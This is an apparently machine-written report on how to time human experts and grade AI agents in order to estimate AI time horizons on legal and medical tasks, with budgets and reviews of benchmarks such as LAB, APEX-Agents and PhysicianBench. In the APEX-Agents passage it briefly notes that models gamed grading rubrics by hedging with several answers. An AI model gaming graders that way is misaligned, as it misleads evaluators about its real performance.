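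The length of each task is the average of the two shortest valid times. This rule keeps one very slow worker from inflating the length, but it also pulls times down, because a third attempt can shorten the average but never lengthen it. Across the suite, the mean length is 2.32 hours, the median 2.03 and the maximum 8.35.

A more serious problem is that the times and the scores use different standards. Experts checked the timed human work fairly quickly, while a strict program graded the AI agents' work with about 22 checks per task. When Zhou and colleagues ran that program on the best human submission for each task, the average score was 28 out of 100, and 29% of the submissions scored zero. The 2.32 hours is therefore the time people take to produce work that an expert accepts after a quick look. Work that would score highly under the program would probably take much longer. To calculate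 a time horizon, a builder would need to time people until their work met the standard applied to the AI.

### A budget for 120 tasks

Suppose a builder wants 24 tasks at each of five lengths, from 15 minutes to a full working week, with three successful attempts at each task.

| Length of task | Expert hours | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 18 | Under 1% |
| 1 hour | 72 | 2% |
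| 4 hours | 288 | 7% |
| 16 hours | 1,152 | 26% |
| 40 hours | 2,880 | 65% |
| Total | 4,410 | 100% |

The total is about 1.7 times the hours spent timing METR's original suite. Almost all of it comes from the two groups with the longest tasks, so adding more short tasks would barely increase it.

Some attempts will fail. According to Tadepalli, 61% of attempts succeeded on HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite. At that rate, and if failures take as long as successes, three successes per task would require about 7,230 hours instead of 4,410. Attempts at week-long tasks probably fail more often, so 7,230 hours may be too low. Paying for three attempts per task regardless of the outcome would keep costs down but leave some tasks without a measured time. In HCAST, only 110 of 189 tasks had at least one successful attempt.

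Writing the tasks also takes time. MBABench-2.0, the spreadsheet benchmark described earlier, took 2,095 person-hours, or about 21 hours for each of its 101 tasks. Poeltl and colleagues estimated how long the tasks take people rather than timing them. At the same rate, 120 tasks would need about 2,490 hours. Someone also has to grade the human work. At a 61% success rate there would be about 590 attempts, and three graders spending an hour each on every attempt would add 1,770 hours. This brings the full budget to roughly 11,490 hours.

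METR pays $75 to $250 an hour, including bonuses, which is a reasonable guide to contractor costs. The rates in the next table are assumptions within that range. A specialist surgeon or a partner at a large law firm would cost more.

| Profession | Assumed hourly rate | Successful attempts only | Full budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salespeople | $75 | $330,000 | $860,000 |
| Accountants | $100 | $440,000 | $1.1 million |
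| Lawyers | $200 | $880,000 | $2.3 million |
| Doctors | $250 | $1.1 million | $2.9 million |

These figures leave out recruitment, management, software and legal advice on confidential records. Ordinary salaries would give a lower total, because contractors usually charge more than the equivalent wage to cover their own benefits and gaps between jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues value GDPval's tasks at median wages, which makes sense for estimating what the work is worth but would usually understate the cost of hiring contractors.

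### Paying again for every model

A builder pays to collect human times once, but pays for grading again with each new model. GDPval uses nine comparisons for each of its 220 tasks. At just over an hour per comparison, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly $200,000 at $100 an hour. Grading a model on the 120-task suite would cost about the same. With six runs per task, as METR does, and three graders each spending an hour on every run, it would take 2,160 hours. Grading five models would take almost as many hours as building the suite.

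Running the models costs much less than paying experts. Poeltl and colleagues spent just over $57,000 on about 2,000 runs of MBABench-2.0, or roughly $30 a run, which is less than a third of what an hour of one accountant's grading costs.

A reliable model grader would therefore save more over the life of a suite than any cut in timing costs, but reliability depends heavily on the task. In *APEX-Agents*, where tasks have about four short criteria each, a model grader agreed with experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. In *FrontierFinance*, where graders judge entire spreadsheet models, a model grader's scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with experts' scores, even with a detailed rubric, and it consistently gave AI work higher marks than the experts did. A builder who can't validate a model grader should budget for expert grading each time a model is tested, or test fewer models.

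### How many tasks are enough?

A suite of 120 tasks is just large enough to estimate a 50% horizon. With 24 tasks of one length, a model with a true success rate of 50% will usually score between 30% and 70%. Fitting a curve across all five lengths helps, because each group adds information about where success falls to 50%. For a model with a true horizon of four hours and the slope from the earlier worked example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.7 hours. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours, at the top of the suite's range, the interval widens to between 19 and 86 hours.

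These intervals assume perfect grading, accurate times and 120 unrelated tasks. If the tasks come in pairs so similar that a model passes or fails both, the suite has only 60 independent tasks, and the interval for a four-hour horizon widens to about two to eight hours. Ten tasks about one invented company may be related in this way, so it is better to invent many companies and write a few tasks for each.

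Adding long tasks helps narrow confidence intervals. After METR more than doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a confidence interval that treats task times as known doesn't reflect errors in times that were estimated rather than measured.

Measuring a 99% horizon requires a much bigger suite, which METR puts at about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. A model that fails 1% of the time would complete 24 tasks without a failure 79% of the time, so we would learn little from a perfect score. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to about 5%.

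The main obstacle to measuring a 99% horizon is writing 600 varied tasks with almost no mistakes. Timing them is a smaller problem because a 99% horizon is usually short. Three attempts at each of 300 15-minute tasks and 300 one-hour tasks would take 1,125 hours, about a quarter of the budget for timing the 120-task suite. But METR says far fewer than 1% of the tasks can be broken or wrongly graded. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero. The independent check of *APEX-Agents* found minor problems in 10% of its tasks, and the expert graders in GDPval disagreed far more than 1% of the time. Current grading methods can't measure a 99% horizon for legal memos or care plans.

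### Where to save

The table ranks ways to cut the 4,410 hours, starting with those that reduce accuracy the least. The percentages are rough estimates of the typical error in the average time for a group of 24 tasks. They assume that individual times vary by roughly the amount implied by the 25% gap between METR's two kinds of average. With three attempts at every task, the error would be about 8%.

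| Way to save | Hours saved | Cost in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a third attempt only when the first two differ widely | Up to 1,470 | Error rises to about 10% |
| Make one attempt at each 40-hour task | 1,920 | Error rises to about 15% for that group |
| Time a third of the 16- and 40-hour tasks and correct experts' estimates for the rest | 2,688 | Error of about 20% for those groups |
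| Use uncorrected expert estimates for all the 16- and 40-hour tasks | 4,032 | Possible bias of 50% or more |
| Infer times from how well models do | Up to 4,410 | Often within a factor of two, but circular |
| Ask a language model for the times | Up to 4,410 | Unknown |

Timing fewer attempts per task loses little accuracy because random errors largely cancel out across tasks. A single attempt can easily be off by a factor of two, but some workers will be unusually fast and others unusually slow. METR found that adding random noise to its human times had little effect on its results. If money is short, cutting attempts is therefore better than cutting tasks. Dropping the 40-hour tasks would save 2,880 hours, but the suite would saturate much sooner.

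A builder can correct experts' time estimates by timing a random sample of the tasks. If the sampled tasks take 1.5 times as long as experts expected, the builder can multiply the other estimates by 1.5. This removes most of the average error, though individual estimates can still be far off, as they were for the forecasts and loan assessments in *FrontierFinance*. If the builder times only the tasks that are easiest to find volunteers for, the correction could be wrong for the rest.

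*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human times for new tasks without timing anyone on them. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks with known times. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the recorded human times, which was better than a language model's estimates. But a time horizon is supposed to show how AI performance relates to human time, and *BRIDGE* assumes that relationship in advance. If models were unusually bad at reading medical charts, it would label chart-reading tasks as long and hide the weakness. Estimates from *BRIDGE* or a language model are still useful for sorting candidate tasks into rough length groups before anyone pays an expert to do them.

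## What can be timed and graded in legal work?

The legal work that best suits a timed suite starts from a fixed set of documents and ends in a written product. Examples are a contract review, a research memo, and a due diligence report on the contracts and liabilities of a company that a client plans to buy. Advice, negotiation and advocacy fit badly because the result depends partly on a client, an opponent or a judge. Several studies have timed lawyers or law students, mostly on tasks of roughly an hour, and two large benchmarks test AI systems on legal assignments. But nobody has published measured human times and AI results for the same legal tasks across a range of lengths, which a legal time horizon would require.

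### Sorting legal work

| Kind of work | Is there a clear end? | Can a grader check it from the files? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding clauses in contracts | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| Due diligence report | Yes | Mostly, if the task's authors know every problem in the files |
| Chronology of a case | Yes | The dates, but not always which events matter |
| Research memo | Partly, since research can always continue | The sources, but the conclusion may be arguable |
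| Drafting a contract or complaint | Partly | The required terms, but less so the quality of the drafting |
| Advising a client | No | Only by knowing what the client wants |
| Negotiation | No | No, because the other side has to agree |
| Arguing in court | Set by the court | No, because the judge and the opponent affect the result |

A suite can still include parts of the work in the bottom rows. In June 2026, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, expanded its benchmark with 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts (Pinkston, 2026, *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation*). A test can present a negotiation at one point and ask for a reply to the other side's latest changes. Graders can judge whether the reply protects the client, but not whether it would have led to a deal.

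A builder can draw tasks for the upper rows from lawyers' timesheets. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* describes an earlier benchmark that was built this way because time entries cover everything lawyers do for clients.

### Lawyers and law students on the clock

Most timed legal studies are designed to measure how much AI speeds people up. A time horizon requires only the data from their control groups, who worked without AI.

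*Lawyering in the Age of AI* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports one of the first randomised trials of AI assistance in legal work. According to The Hindu, 60 Minnesota law students drafted a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. Each student used GPT-4 on two of the assignments and worked without AI on the other two. With GPT-4, the complaint took 32% less time, and quality improved significantly only on the contract. The trial produced about 30 unaided attempts at each assignment, ten times as many as in the 120-task budget above.

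A second trial had 127 students and six tasks, including a research memo, a nondisclosure agreement and a motion. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports time savings of 14% to 37% with Vincent AI, a legal research tool, and 12% to 28% with OpenAI's o1-preview. The control group's times in minutes could serve as the human baseline for a time horizon, which percentage savings can't provide.

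The newest Minnesota trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, gave about 100 students a sequence of tasks, including reading a packet of legal sources and writing a memo of around 750 words summarising the law. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) notes that students averaged 70 minutes without AI and 61 with it, under a limit of 75 minutes. With an average so close to the limit, at least two-thirds of the unaided group must have worked for more than an hour. Many probably ran out of time, so the average without a limit would likely be longer than 70 minutes. The researchers also don't know how the students divided their time between reading and writing.

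Other trials cover narrower work. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) timed 206 law students on tasks that involved reading legal complaints, and found that AI highlighting cut the time by 30% while AI summaries made no difference. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a custom AI tool for reviewing debt cases in which the defendant never responded, and found gains in speed and accuracy. Reviews like these are good candidates for a suite's shorter tasks because people do them often and can check the result against a list of requirements.

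Two studies by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, included practising lawyers. For one, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), law firms supplied questions and reference answers from seven kinds of work. An outside legal services company recruited "average" lawyers, who received the questions as if from an ordinary client and didn't know they were in a study. They had two weeks to reply and reported their own times. On the three kinds of work that every AI product attempted (extracting data, answering questions about a document and summarising), the lawyers averaged 38 minutes and 36 seconds per question. Some of the documents were hundreds of pages long.

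The lawyers probably behaved more naturally because they didn't know about the study, but their self-reported times have the same weaknesses as timesheets. A bigger problem is that much of their work would have failed a strict test. They met about 71% of the grading criteria on data extraction, 70% on document questions and 50% on summaries. The 39-minute average can't be used to estimate a time horizon until someone sets a pass mark and excludes the work that falls below it.

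| Task | Who did it | Time without AI | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about documents, extraction and summaries | Practising lawyers | 39 minutes | Self-reported, and includes poor answers |
| Short memo from a packet of sources | Law students | 70 minutes | Limit of 75 minutes |
| 96 tasks from *APEX-Agents* | Experts in law, banking and consulting | 82 minutes | No separate figure for law |
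| 50 complex legal tasks in a vendor's test | Nobody | 6 hours | Estimated, not timed |

The last row comes from Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells the AI product it tested. The product finished each task in under eight minutes, but only the machine times were measured. The human times are estimates, so comparing the two is little help in working out how long the tasks really are.

The best human baselines for tasks of about an hour are the control groups in the Minnesota trials, because the researchers chose the assignments and have many attempts at each one. They would still need to convert quality scores into passes and fails. The resulting time horizon would also be based on students' times, and students probably take longer than a lawyer with five years' experience. For tasks of half a day or more, there are only estimates of how long people take.

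### Harvey's benchmark has a pass rule but no human times

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, comes closest to the longer assignments that law firms give junior lawyers. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 expert-written grading criteria, or about 60 per task. The designers started with real client matters and divided them into tasks a junior lawyer would do. Each task has an instruction averaging 50 words and a set of files, some of them irrelevant, and the agent must produce a document that a partner could review.

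In one example, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent must find the contracts that give someone new rights if the company changes hands, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The files include eight important contracts and nine planted problems. The rubric has 57 criteria, such as spotting that one licence would stop being exclusive and adding up the total financial exposure.

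LAB uses all-pass scoring. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the economics of the deal. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), they tested models on a hold-out set. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks, at about $51 and 22 minutes per task.

Scores have since risen. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) cites an October 2026 run by Vals AI in which the best model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks. The November update, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.1%, at $10.55 and 29 minutes per task. Meta's Muse Ember passed 25% at 12 cents per task. With only 120 hold-out tasks, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the ranking is very uncertain.

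Before the update, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the hold-out set because no answer could meet them. Under all-pass scoring, one such criterion makes a task impossible to pass, so if each had been in a different task, 14% of the suite would have been impossible. Vals AI had also found that the model graders couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, which matters a great deal when the task is to mark up a contract.

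Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a condition to the same pass rule. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 has the best score, 20.8%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than Astra for Law (96.0% against 94.4%) but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%.

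Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis do not report timing lawyers on LAB or testing how many tasks a lawyer would pass. The pass rate matters almost as much as the time. If a lawyer had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, and mistakes were independent, they would meet all 60 criteria of a task, and so pass it, only 5% of the time. A suite builder who kept only successful attempts would then need about 20 attempts for each usable time. Lawyers may pass more often than that, but the Vals AI report gives reason to doubt it. On a question that required 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements, the lawyers got 39% of them right.

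### APEX-Agents: 24% to 82%, on different versions

Corporate law accounts for 160 of the 480 tasks in Mercor's *APEX-Agents*. Vidgen and colleagues report that experts estimated these tasks would take 2.4 hours on average, compared with 1.7 for consulting tasks and 1.4 for banking tasks. Most of the legal tasks need only a short reply, and 20 require the agent to produce or edit a file.

When the test launched in January 2026, the best model passed 24.0% of all tasks, and the best score in law was 25.9%. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 82.4% across the three fields, according to Mercor. Much of the rise from 24.0% to 82.4% is probably real, but the two figures come from different versions of the test.

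Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain the changes in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They kept 80 tasks per field and had experts check three times that the files point to a single correct answer. They also changed the grading, because models had learned to raise their scores by offering several answers at once. The old rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present, while the new grader gives no credit for this hedging. Clearer tasks raised scores overall, but the new grading lowered them for some models. Models are still inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the leading models in September, solved 56.3% of tasks in all four attempts.

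Gemini 4 Argon leads both benchmarks, but passes 82% of tasks on one and 27% on the other. The length of the rubrics could explain much of the gap. On LAB, the model meets 96.3% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would pass 86% of tasks with four criteria, the average in the original *APEX-Agents*, and 10% of tasks with 60. Its actual LAB score is higher than 10% because errors cluster in the harder tasks. Criteria also differ in difficulty between the benchmarks, so this calculation doesn't prove that rubric length explains the gap. But it does mean the gap is only weak evidence that AI does worse on longer legal tasks.

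All three companies behind these legal benchmarks have a commercial interest in them. Harvey was recently valued at $11 billion, and LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that Harvey's own choices determine what LAB treats as good legal work. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks as data. It developed *APEX-Agents* with Harvey and the software company Box. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which supplies AI developers with human experts and data, and they disclose that micro1 publishes three of the legal benchmarks they cite. Vals AI is more independent, but it has customer relationships with some of the companies it tests, and it let them withdraw their products from its legal reports before publication.

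### Why legal answers are hard to mark

The right answer to a legal question depends on the place and the date. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared lawyers with four AI products on 200 research questions. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, was three. Colorado's law then lapsed on July 1, just before the AI products took the test, which reduced the correct number to two. A suite should therefore state the jurisdiction and a fixed date in every task, or supply the relevant law in the files.

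Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about how much an answer should include. In the same study, the lawyers scored 69% and the AI products between 74% and 78%. Vals AI attributes the lawyers' lower scores partly to their tendency to write short answers. They got 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits and trade associations, where they gave the general rule without properly explaining the exceptions. A client deciding whether to worry about an investigation would need those exceptions, while a colleague who wanted a quick reminder might not. Telling people and AI systems who the reader is and how long the answer should be would remove some of this disagreement.

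Some disagreement is about the law itself. If a contract clause has two plausible readings, a careful lawyer may explain both, and a grader could mistake this for the hedging that Mercor now penalises. In such cases, the rubric should reward answers that identify the ambiguity and recommend a course of action, rather than require one reading.

As Harvey argues, one missed clause can spoil otherwise good work. But LAB's criteria also cover formatting, and a memo with the wrong heading is still useful. The research study's scoring guide has a more practical test for minor faults, deducting points for presentation if a lawyer would need at least 15 minutes to correct the answer before sharing it. A suite could combine the two approaches by requiring every essential point but allowing faults that a supervisor could fix in a few minutes.

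### A legal task that could go into a suite

The following task is similar to Harvey's acquisition example but smaller. A client wants to buy all the shares of a fictional cold-storage company on June 30. A partner asks which of the company's contracts require consent or advance notice before the sale.

| Part | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| Files | A deal summary, 14 contracts with their amendments, ten less relevant documents, the firm's memo template and a note setting out the governing law on a fixed date |
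| Product | A table of the contracts that need action and a two-page memo to the partner |
| Essential criteria (all required) | Finds all six contracts that need action; lists no others; gives May 1 as the deadline for a 60-day notice; applies an amendment that removes one consent right; notices that losing the largest customer would put the company in default on its loan; contains no material false statement |
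| Other criteria (eight of ten required) | Matters such as clause references, order of priority and length |
| Graders | Three corporate lawyers, who mark unlabelled human and AI work and decide by majority |
| People timed | Three corporate lawyers with three to six years' experience who have never seen the files |

Several of the contracts prohibit the company from transferring ("assigning") them to someone else. According to the note on the law, a sale of shares doesn't trigger these clauses, because the company remains a party to each contract. Someone who searches only for the word "assignment" will therefore list too many contracts. The note also means graders don't have to settle a disputed legal question.

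The lawyers would use their normal tools, except for AI, while software records their active time. The task might take about half a day, which a pilot could check. A 12-hour limit would avoid the problem in the Minnesota trial. If a memo fails, the graders should return it without saying what is missing, since naming the overlooked contract would save the lawyer most of the remaining work. The task's length is the geometric mean of the lawyers' times to produce an acceptable memo, including revisions. The builder should also report how many lawyers passed on the first try, for comparison with an AI agent that gets only one attempt.

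Adding connections between the documents is a better way to lengthen a contract review task than adding another 50 contracts, which would mostly repeat the same short review. For example, a guarantee could depend on a lease that depends on a permit. The lawyer would then have to keep more of the deal in mind at once.

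## Which parts of a doctor's work can be timed?

The easiest medical tasks to time are those done from a patient's record, such as a specialist's written advice to another doctor. Work done with the patient needs an actor or a simulation, and no set of files can replace a physical examination. A few studies have timed doctors on cases that AI systems also attempted, but the average times were all between about four and 12 minutes, too narrow a range to fit a success-duration curve. The newest tests of clinical AI use more realistic tasks but don't appear to report how long clinicians take. Many medical tasks take only minutes but can kill someone if done badly, so a 50% horizon is less informative in medicine than in software.

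### Records and patients

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121 medical tasks that a language model might do, from writing progress notes to choosing billing codes. Twenty-nine clinicians helped develop the list. The table sorts some common kinds of work by whether a clinician who has never met the patient could do them from files.

| Work | Self-contained? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
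| Choosing billing codes for a finished note | Yes | Trained coders sometimes disagree |
| Answering a question from a patient's chart | Yes | The task's author has to know everything in the chart |
| Specialist's written reply to another doctor | Yes | Several plans may be acceptable |
| Reading a scan | Yes, with earlier scans and the reason for the request | Confirming the answer may take a biopsy or months of follow-up |
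| Discharge summary or referral letter | Mostly | Some of what the doctor knows was never written down |
| Note on a visit | Only with a recording or transcript | The examination may not be audible |
| Taking a patient's history | Only with an actor or simulation | The answers depend on the questions |
| Physical examination | No | It needs a body |
| Managing an illness over years | No | Later events affect the result |

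The specialist's reply to a primary care doctor's question, often called an e-consult, is especially suitable for timing. The specialist reads the record and answers in writing, usually without meeting the patient, and so is a low-context worker in normal practice. A discharge summary is less suitable because the doctor who treated the patient all week might write it in 15 minutes, while a stranger would first have to read the whole chart.

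Ongoing care is the hardest to fit into a suite. Clinicians and other experts interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) described tasks ranging from instant decisions in surgery to care lasting years, which fixed test questions can't capture. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 medical benchmarks and built an index from five of them. It found that only seven of the 1,034 tasks in those five mainly concern follow-up or monitoring.

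### Doctors on the clock

Two randomised trials of GPT-4 provide some of the best timing data, because their control groups worked without AI. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. The doctors without AI took a median of 9.4 minutes per case and scored 74%. Those with GPT-4 took 8.7 minutes and scored 76%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

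The second trial, in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested how doctors decide what to do next for a patient. For example, an immediate biopsy of a suspicious spot on the lung may be right for someone unlikely to return, while a scheduled one may suit someone who will. The trial had 92 doctors and five cases. Doctors using GPT-4 took almost two minutes longer per case than the control group and scored about seven points higher.

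GPT-4 is now long out of date, and some later work, such as the trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, has focused on how doctors and AI should work together. A 2026 comparison by Huang, Ling and colleagues, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, is more useful for timing. They gave 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease to doctors at three levels of experience and to PULSE, an AI agent that searches the medical literature.

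| Study and unaided group | Time per case | Score | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 9.4 minutes | 74% | 92% (GPT-4) |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 11.5 minutes | 36% | 44% (GPT-4) |
| Huang and colleagues, one senior specialist | 7.4 minutes | 66% | 57% (PULSE) |
| Huang and colleagues, junior specialists | 6.3 minutes | 35% | 57% (PULSE) |
| Huang and colleagues, residents (doctors in training) | 4.2 minutes | 23% | 57% (PULSE) |

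None of these studies can provide a time horizon as it stands. Both Goh trials used one-hour sessions and timed only the cases participants completed, so they probably missed some of the slowest attempts. The management rubrics have no pass mark. Goh and colleagues explain that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, because the rubrics award points for every answer the experts considered reasonable. Unlike HealthBench's rubrics, they don't deduct points for wrong answers.

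The results from Huang and colleagues show why timing has to account for accuracy. Residents were the fastest and the most often wrong, so their average time would make these look like four-minute tasks. Dividing total time by the number of correct diagnoses gives about 11 minutes for the senior specialist and 18 for each of the other groups. But the study had only one senior specialist, so it can't separate the effect of experience from that person's habits.

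Radiology looks like a good source of timed work, because the software records when a radiologist opens a scan and signs the report. But large trials don't always measure minutes per scan. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening in more than 80,000 women, for example, found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, but that figure doesn't show how long each reading took. Experiments that do time radiologists often contain more abnormal scans than usual, and the readers know that no patient depends on the answer. Both differences can change how fast and carefully they work. Tests of general-purpose models also include few scans. Only two of the 1,034 tasks in *InclusionMed* require looking at an image.

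### The newest clinical tests

HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's successor to HealthBench for clinicians' own questions. It has 525 conversations about consultations, documentation and research, graded with physicians' rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* found that GPT-6 Astra scored above 61 on each of five kinds of clinical work in the test.

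The physicians' score is a good human baseline for quality, but it comes without times. The test is also deliberately hard. About a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. As with Mercor's accounting companies, this selection would make a horizon look too short.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a suite of real assignments, with 100 tasks adapted from e-consults and similar cases at Stanford. The agent searches a de-identified patient record, places orders and writes up its advice. To pass a task, it must meet every checkpoint, with about seven per task on average. In May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 46% of tasks on a typical attempt but only 28% on all three attempts. By November, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 62%, according to *InclusionMed*.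 In the original evaluation, agents commonly failed by recommending the right prescription or test in the written note but never ordering it.

Human times would make this 62% much more informative. Using the slope from the earlier worked example, 62% would imply a 50% horizon of about 53 minutes if every task took a specialist 30 minutes, or about three and a half hours if every task took two hours.

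MedHELM covers the widest range of work, with 35 benchmarks across its 121 tasks. Bedi and colleagues report the cost of running each model but don't seem to give clinicians' times. Models from early 2025 did best at writing notes and communicating with patients, and worst at administration, including billing codes. Administration is still difficult for models; the best ones tested in *InclusionMed* completed only 25% of tasks on CHI-Bench, which includes deciding whether an insurer should approve a treatment.

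### Timing doctors from record logs

Hospitals already collect far more time data than a suite builder could afford to buy. Electronic health record systems log who opened which chart, what they viewed and when they typed. Software can calculate working time from this log by adding up the gaps between actions, excluding any longer than a chosen cut-off.

The measured time depends heavily on the cut-off for inactivity. Suppose a doctor opens a chart at 2:00, reads with only a few clicks until 2:06, and types a discharge summary until 2:09. The doctor starts typing again at 2:31 and signs the summary at 2:38. With a cut-off of five minutes, the measured time is 16 minutes. With a cut-off of a few seconds, most of the reading is left out and the measured time is little more than ten minutes. If the doctor spent the 22-minute break on the phone to the patient's pharmacy about the medicines, the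 task took 38 minutes, but the log would look the same if the doctor had been at lunch.

Logs also miss conversations and thinking away from the screen, and they don't show whether the work was good. Most logged times come from doctors who already know the patient. Recent logs increasingly include AI-assisted work. The Decoder cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice, up from 48% a year earlier. A builder who wants unaided times may have to use older logs.

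For these reasons, logs can't replace baselines from hired doctors, but they could reduce how many baselines a builder needs. A hospital could use logs to choose tasks of typical lengths, then hire doctors to do a random sample of those tasks and compare their times with the logged ones. The same comparison could help check Medicare's time estimates for consultations. E-consults are the best place to start, because the specialist rarely knows the patient and the task clearly ends when the specialist sends the reply.

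### Simulated patients

Medical schools have long trained actors, known as standardised patients, to play the same case for every student. AI researchers often replace the actor with a language model that answers questions using a hidden case file. They can then give every doctor and AI system the same patient at little cost.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) used this approach to test doctors and models on difficult cases that they had to investigate step by step. Doctors with a median of 12 years' experience reached the right diagnosis 20% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 78.6% of the time. Costs were also much higher with o3, at $7,850 per case against $2,963 for the doctors. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they weren't allowed to look anything up.

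Models do much worse on a case when they have to ask for information. Liu and colleagues note that in AgentClinic, an earlier simulation, diagnostic accuracy could fall to a tenth of its level on written cases. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) built simulated patients from real hospital records and found that the models' main weaknesses were interaction and coordination. On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models in *InclusionMed* did worst on criteria about gathering or clarifying information. Only 79 of the project's 388 candidate benchmarks involve several rounds of interaction.

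Evidence suggests that simulated patients don't behave enough like real people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people and asked them to decide what was wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in less than 35%. Tests with simulated users didn't predict this failure. The participants were also playing a role, so people who are actually ill might behave differently from them.

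Simulations may also distort times. A typed conversation with a model that answers every question clearly could be faster or slower than a spoken one with a frightened patient who wanders off the subject. No published study seems to compare how long the same consultation takes with a simulated patient, an actor and a real patient. Until one does, suite builders should report times from simulated consultations separately from times for work on records.

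### Short tasks with serious consequences

Checking whether a drug dose is safe for someone with weak kidneys may take a doctor two minutes, and a mistake can be fatal. A success rate of 50%, or even 90%, would be useless on such a task. The table shows the 50% horizon a system would need for higher success rates on ten-minute tasks, using the slope from the earlier worked example.

| Success rate on ten-minute tasks | Failures per 1,000 tasks | 50% horizon needed |
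| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 33 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 | 470 hours |

These figures come from extending the curve far beyond the data, and a different slope would change them a lot. But even a system that could do half of all week-long tasks might still get about one in 100 ten-minute decisions wrong.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do, but all-pass scoring counts a missing follow-up date the same as a fatal dose. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* suggests also considering how long an error stays in the record. Entering the wrong allergy takes seconds but may affect a patient's treatment for years. A medical suite should therefore report the rate of serious errors separately from the horizon. Measuring that rate takes hundreds of attempts, for the same reason that measuring a 99% horizon does.

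Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty. Huang and colleagues found that the senior specialist tended to spend longer on cases that participants more often got wrong, but the correlation was only about 0.3. For residents it was weaker and not statistically significant. METR found a much closer relationship in software, but its tasks ranged from seconds to many hours. The endocrinology cases mostly took a few minutes each, and Fithian found that within that range length is a poor predictor of difficulty even in software. The study therefore doesn't show that length would be a poor measure over a wider range, but a great deal of clinical work falls within this narrow one.

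Long medical tasks are harder to find. By METR's definition, seeing 20 unrelated patients is 20 short tasks, even if it takes all day. But when a doctor has to divide attention among patients, a shift is arguably one long task, and tests that present one patient at a time leave out much of the difficulty. *Asclepius* (2026) tested agents on simulated clinical shifts and found that the agents usually reached the right diagnosis but failed to complete critical actions fully and on time.

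### A medical task that could go into a suite

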